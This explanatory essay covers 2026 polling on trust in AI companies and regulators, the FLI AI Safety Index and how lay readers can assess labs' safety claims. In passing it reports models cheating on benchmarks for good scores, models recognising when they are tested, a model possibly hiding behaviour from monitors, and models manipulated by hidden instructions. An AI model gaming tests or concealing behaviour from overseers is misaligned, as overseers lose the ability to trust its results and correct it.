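When pollsters asked people in 2026 whether they trusted AI companies and the governments that might restrain those companies, most of the answers were unfavorable to both. Few people, however, could say who appoints the head of the EU AI Office or what METR may publish about Anthropic.

### What the polls found

Five American polls together cover companies and government. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) deals mainly with companies, while CBS News (2026) polled with YouGov on government policy. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes from a progressive polling project. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders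 Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) comes from a consultancy that advises leaders on technology and public opinion.

| Poll | Who took part | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | 1,277 US adults, online, over four days to 20 September; margin of error 3 points | Whether AI companies have gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society | 73% worry that they have not |
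| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults; published 30 September | Whether to make AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| The same poll | The same | How much they trust the leaders of AI companies | 24% a lot or some; 74% not so much or not at all |
| CBS News and YouGov | 2,064 US adults, 13 to 15 May; margin 2.7 points | Whether US government policy will make sure people use AI appropriately | Two-thirds say certainly or probably not |
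| Navigator Research | Americans; published 21 October | Which three bodies they most trust to regulate AI | Independent experts 48%, a new federal agency 33%, AI companies 21%, none 17% |
| Veleonis | 1,566 registered voters, 2 to 4 May; margin 2.5 points | Which of eight technology companies they trust most to develop AI responsibly | 59% none or unsure; Google came first with 10% |

Most people want somebody to hold AI companies to a standard but doubt that the government will do it well. In the Veleonis poll, 58% wanted more federal regulation of AI and 83% distrusted Congress to regulate it responsibly. Together, these views may explain why so many of Navigator's respondents chose experts from outside both government and industry.

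Question wording affects some of these figures. Navigator's respondents could pick only three bodies, so the 79% who left out AI companies did not necessarily distrust them. Quinnipiac's question mentioned slower development as a downside of safety standards, but not the risk of falling behind other countries. Reuters/Ipsos did ask people to choose between safe development and staying ahead of the rest of the world, and 73% chose safety. Veleonis has a financial interest in its results, because companies that believe they have a trust problem may hire it.

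Britons do not view the industry any more favourably. TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* reports that 59% had an unfavourable opinion of AI companies, compared with 52% for arms manufacturers and 64% for social media companies. Tobacco and gambling firms were far more unpopular, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*. Trust in governments to regulate AI varies much more between countries. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. The share was 89% in India, 44% in the United States and 22% in Greece.

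### Why low trust may still be badly placed

These polls measure how much people trust AI companies, but not whether that trust depends on the evidence. Suppose companies make ten safety claims, five with good outside evidence and five with none. One group of people gives every claim a 30% chance of being true. Another gives the well-supported claims 50% and the others 10%. Average trust is 30% in both groups, though only the second takes the evidence into account. To tell the groups apart, a pollster would have to ask about particular claims and vary the evidence behind them.

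Few polls do this. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI* (2026), a November question for Americans, asked for a single rating covering every leader and every subject. O'Neill would presumably have objected that it didn't specify what the leaders were being trusted to do. YouGov's *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), a September question for Britons, was better because it asked about a specific task, controlling AI models and preventing people from using them to hack confidential data. But it still asked about all the companies at once.

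Where polls compare companies, familiarity seems to matter more than safety records. Veleonis found that voters viewed Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft favourably, by 20 points on average, and viewed Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI unfavourably, by 20 to 42 points. Most people have used the first four companies' products for years, which tells them how well the products work but very little about tests for dangerous capabilities. In Britain, daily users of AI were the only group with more favourable than unfavourable opinions of AI companies (41% to 34%), while 76% of non-users had unfavourable ones. Using AI may make people like the companies, or people who dislike the companies may avoid AI, but either way they haven't learned much about catastrophic risk.

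Opinions of individual executives look equally shallow. TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI* describes a survey by CNBC and Generation Lab of 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34. At least 65% of them distrusted each of nine industry figures to act responsibly on AI, and slightly more distrusted Amodei (75%) than Altman or Zuckerberg (about 70%). Among voters in the Veleonis poll, however, Amodei was the least unpopular of the three. The difference might be due to the respondents' ages or to a lack of firm opinions about the three executives.

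Amodei thinks people distrust AI because they have distrusted companies, governments and the technology industry for decades. *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (Common Dreams, 2026) quotes him calling this "fundamentally a crisis of trust". In the longer passage quoted by Willison (2026), he said publicity would not solve the problem but "actually curing cancer" would. A cure would show that an AI company can keep a promise to benefit people, but not that it reports its test failures honestly. People who trusted its safety claims more because of the cure would be making the same mistake as those who trust Google because they like its search engine.

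### What labels and disclosures do to trust

In a 2023 study of 302 people, Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues found that a certification label increased participants' trust in AI and their willingness to use it, whether the stakes were low or high. The study did not test whether people could tell an earned label from a meaningless one.

Benjamin Edelman studied the trust seals that websites displayed in the 2000s and found that sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. TRUSTe did little checking, and untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from looking respectable. The seal of a rival certifier with somewhat stricter rules was a weak sign of a good site. AI companies that badly need to reassure their customers could likewise be the most eager to buy a certificate that is easy to get.

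Disclosing a conflict of interest can also backfire. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment in which people guessed the value of the coins in a jar after hearing from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Advisers who earned more for accurate guesses suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more for high guesses suggested about $20 when the incentive was secret and about $24 when it was disclosed. Guessers who knew about the incentive discounted the advice, but not by enough, and they did worse than those who weren't told. Advisers may have felt free to exaggerate once people had been warned, or may have exaggerated to offset the discount they expected.

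Estimating coins in a jar is very different from evaluating a system card, but the experiment suggests that knowing a company profits from a claim gives lay readers little protection by itself, because they don't know how much to discount the claim. Someone else has to check whether it is true.

### Choosing which experts to believe

Lay people usually handle technical questions by deciding which experts to believe. Elizabeth Anderson set out criteria for doing this in a 2011 article on scientific testimony, with climate change as her main example. She thought that anyone with a secondary education and access to the internet could apply them:

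- **Competence.** Does the person have training in the relevant field, do research in it and have the respect of others who do?
- **Honesty.** Does the person have a conflict of interest or a history of faking results, quoting selectively or misrepresenting opponents?
- **Responsiveness to criticism.** Does the person share data, submit work to other experts and stop repeating claims that they have refuted?
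- **Consensus.** Do the experts who pass the other tests agree?

The criteria work well for climate change, because thousands of scientists at universities and public institutes study it and overwhelmingly agree that human activity is warming the planet. They work less well for frontier AI. Many of the most competent people work for developers, since only developers have the newest models and the records of how they were trained. According to Stanford's AI Index, about 71% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada took jobs in industry in 2022, up from 41% in 2011. Readers must therefore either exclude many of the people who know most or rely on experts with a conflict of interest, whose shares may rise in value when their employer releases a new model.

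Lay people also can't defer to an expert consensus on AI risk, because there isn't one. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Even if the industry's experts did all agree, the strength of that evidence would depend on how independently they had reached their views. The philosopher Alvin Goldman pointed out in 2001 that followers who would agree with a guru whatever he said add no evidence for his claims. Agreement among fifty scientists at one company is better evidence than that, but much weaker than agreement among fifty independent scientists, because the company's scientists have seen the same private test results and any who thought the work too dangerous might have left.

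Responsiveness to criticism is the most useful sign for non-experts, because they can often see it without understanding the science. When METR criticised Anthropic's staff survey, for example, Anthropic changed its argument, and METR published both versions of its review. Readers can also look for narrower points on which industry experts and critics with no stake in the companies agree. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo, for instance, both accept that models sometimes recognise when they are being tested, so anyone can rely on that without deciding how likely extinction is. Critics need the same scrutiny as companies, since a campaigner may gain donations and attention from alarming claims.

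### The AI Safety Index as an intermediary

Most people will not compare experts themselves, so they need someone to do it for them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, tries to do this for nine companies in its twice-yearly *AI Safety Index* (2026).

For the July 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence up to 3 June from public documents, journalism, outside tests and a survey of the companies. It arranged the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside reviewers graded the domains closest to their expertise and could weigh the indicators within a domain as they liked. The institute averaged their grades for each domain and then averaged the six results.

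| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Risk assessment | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | F | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D |
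| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

Existential safety here means preparation for AI systems that could match or exceed human abilities. Small differences in the table mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ in the previous edition to C, but it missed a C+ by only 0.02 points. The institute also keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the seven reviewers disagreed.

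A more serious weakness of the index is that the institute, by its own admission, cannot verify what companies say and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. A company could therefore get an undeserved good grade by describing practices it ignores, while one that followed good practices without disclosing them would do badly. Lack of disclosure may have affected some of the lowest grades, since Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey. A good grade is some evidence that a company is open, but weaker evidence that it is safe.

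The Future of Life Institute is open about its leanings. In a summary of the index, it says it wants to create "reputational pressure" on companies to do better. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed a 2025 call, which the institute organised, to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Some reviewers are campaigners as well as experts. On the institute's page for the index, David Krueger, who founded the advocacy group Evitable, calls the companies' lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous".

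These leanings seem to affect the companies' grades more than their ranking. Both indicators are in the information sharing domain, and the institute's views probably matter most in existential safety. If a reader drops those two domains and averages the other four letter grades, Anthropic gets about 2.7, OpenAI 2.2, Google DeepMind 2.0 and Meta 1.3, the same order as before. But this check can't remove a bias that the reviewers brought to every domain.

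NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, an AFP story, reports that Mistral objected to its last place on the grounds that the index's framework does not suit how it develops models, which anyone can download and modify. The objection is fair for some safeguards, since a developer can't control a model on someone else's computer, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had no published safety framework. The story puts DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth, but the index has them the other way round, so it's safer to check rankings in the original table.

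An intermediary that tests models itself doesn't have to take companies' word for as much. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker with 17 benchmarks from Gray Swan, an AI safety company. One benchmark measures how often a model cheats to get a good score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 4.1% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Gray Swan developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, but the partnership evidently didn't stop it from reporting that one of Nvidia's own models was the easiest to manipulate with hidden instructions. The tracker can't show how a company uses models internally or whether its managers listen to the safety team, which the index at least tries to judge.

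### A procedure for readers

A reader without technical training can assess a safety claim by asking six questions about it:

1. What exactly does the company claim, about which version of which model?
2. Who gains if people believe it?
3. Who checked this claim, as opposed to some other claim in the same document?
4. What could the checkers see, and could they publish a bad result?
5. What has the company done about similar claims and promises in the past?
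6. What would change the verdict?

If the answer to the first question is too vague for anyone to prove it wrong, the reader can stop there and treat the claim as advertising. If a company doesn't say who checked the claim, the reader can reasonably assume for now that nobody outside the company did. The reader can believe the claim, disbelieve it or withhold judgment, and will often withhold judgment. How much evidence to demand depends on the decision. Someone who wants help with a cover letter needs far less assurance than a hospital connecting the model to patients' records.

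### Anthropic's "low" risk

The summary of Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 gives a "low" rating for misalignment, with no number attached. The rating rests on an August risk report that was published before the model was released. According to its contents page, the report's misalignment assessment centres on Mythos 5 and a "Model 2" and covers other models briefly at the end. To accept the rating, a reader therefore has to accept both the report's argument and that it applies to Opus 5.5.

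Even a lay reader can see that the argument depends on vague estimates of probability. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe and pervasive misalignment that it hasn't noticed. If they did, it thinks catastrophe is only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If "very unlikely" means 1% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the chance that such misalignment exists and that the defences against it would fail is 0.4%. If "very unlikely" means 5%, the chance is 2%. Anthropic's wording fits both figures, though many people would call the first low and the second alarming.

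Anthropic gains from the claim, particularly because it was about to sell shares to the public. Zvi's *AI #195* dates the listing to November, two months after the card.

The question about checkers is the most revealing here. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that outside evaluators, including METR, tested the model before release. The next sentence says that the model got the best result so far on Anthropic's own alignment test. METR (2026), which had ten business days of remote access, did not assess alignment, but a hurried reader could easily conclude that it had confirmed this result. Its work gives almost no support to the "low", so what METR could see and publish hardly matters for this claim.

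In July, Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 still described Fable 5's alignment risk as "very low". Anthropic later raised the rating to "low", which shows some willingness to admit bad news but also suggests that the earlier rating was overconfident. An outside reader had already made a similar criticism of an earlier model's card. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* praises that card as thorough and honest but finds that its reassurance sometimes "outruns the evidence".

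So the best position is to suspend judgement while leaning slightly towards Anthropic's view. It would be reasonable to be much more confident in that view if METR's embedded team, which has the right to contest redactions, reviewed the misalignment argument favourably, and much less confident if evidence emerged that a model had hidden its behaviour from the company's monitors.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra

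In its September statements about GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave a warning by rating the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, but it also gave an implicit reassurance. It released the model anyway, so it evidently thought its restrictions on the most advanced cyber features and its other controls were enough.

Most people can accept the warning without much more evidence. It was only partly against OpenAI's interest, but if it is wrong, most people who believe it will only have taken some unnecessary precautions. The reassurance needs more evidence because OpenAI benefits from it directly, and people who never use Astra could be harmed if it is wrong.

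Outsiders can check part of the reassurance. Anyone with access to the public version can try to make it help with an attack, much as the engineers in West Virginia could drive a Volkswagen. One method that works repeatedly would refute the claim that the restrictions hold. But outsiders can't see how OpenAI vets users. The restrictions on customers also don't cover OpenAI's own use of its models, and the attack on Hugging Face began in an internal evaluation.

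A lack of criticism in an OpenAI system card is not very reassuring either. In its answers about o3 for the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index, OpenAI said it had "the final say" over what system cards included about outside testers' work. Its November 2026 agreements give some assessors more freedom, but the agreements came after Astra's release. The latest index recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override its internal safety advisers, and that it assess the risks of internal use before widespread use begins.

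A reader should therefore believe the warning and suspend judgement on the safeguards. Independent testers would help settle whether the safeguards work if they could attack the restrictions freely and publish the results. This verdict applies only to GPT-6 Astra. According to Zvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI's latest frontier model by late November was GPT-6.2 Astra. Gray Swan's good result for that model on cheating does not show whether its cyber restrictions work.

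### The cost of blanket cynicism

All this takes more effort than assuming that every AI company lies. People who assume this will seldom fall for a false reassurance, but if many people do, companies lose a reason to tell the truth.

Suppose a developer discovers an embarrassing incident that nobody else knows about. Publishing it would cost $10 million in lost sales, but would also bring in $15 million of new business if every customer gave the company credit for candour. Publishing is then profitable only if more than two-thirds of customers give that credit. If half of them assume that the company is hiding something worse, it makes more money by staying silent. Customers who trusted the company completely would also give it no financial reason to publish, because it would have their business either way.

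Distrustful people can also be bad judges of character. In experiments in the 1990s, the Japanese psychologist Toshio Yamagishi and his colleagues found that people who generally trusted others were better than distrustful people at predicting who would cooperate in a game for money. Yamagishi suggested that distrustful people avoid dealing with strangers and so get less practice at telling who is honest. The finding may not fully apply to companies, because he studied individuals and companies employ professionals to make a good impression. Even so, readers who dismiss every system card without reading it will not learn to recognize a weak one.

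People can reject cynicism and still be strict with the companies. The 86% of Americans who want independent safety standards need only believe that some developers might be dishonest and that outsiders can't tell which. A thorough cynic has less reason to want such standards, since he would distrust the inspectors too.
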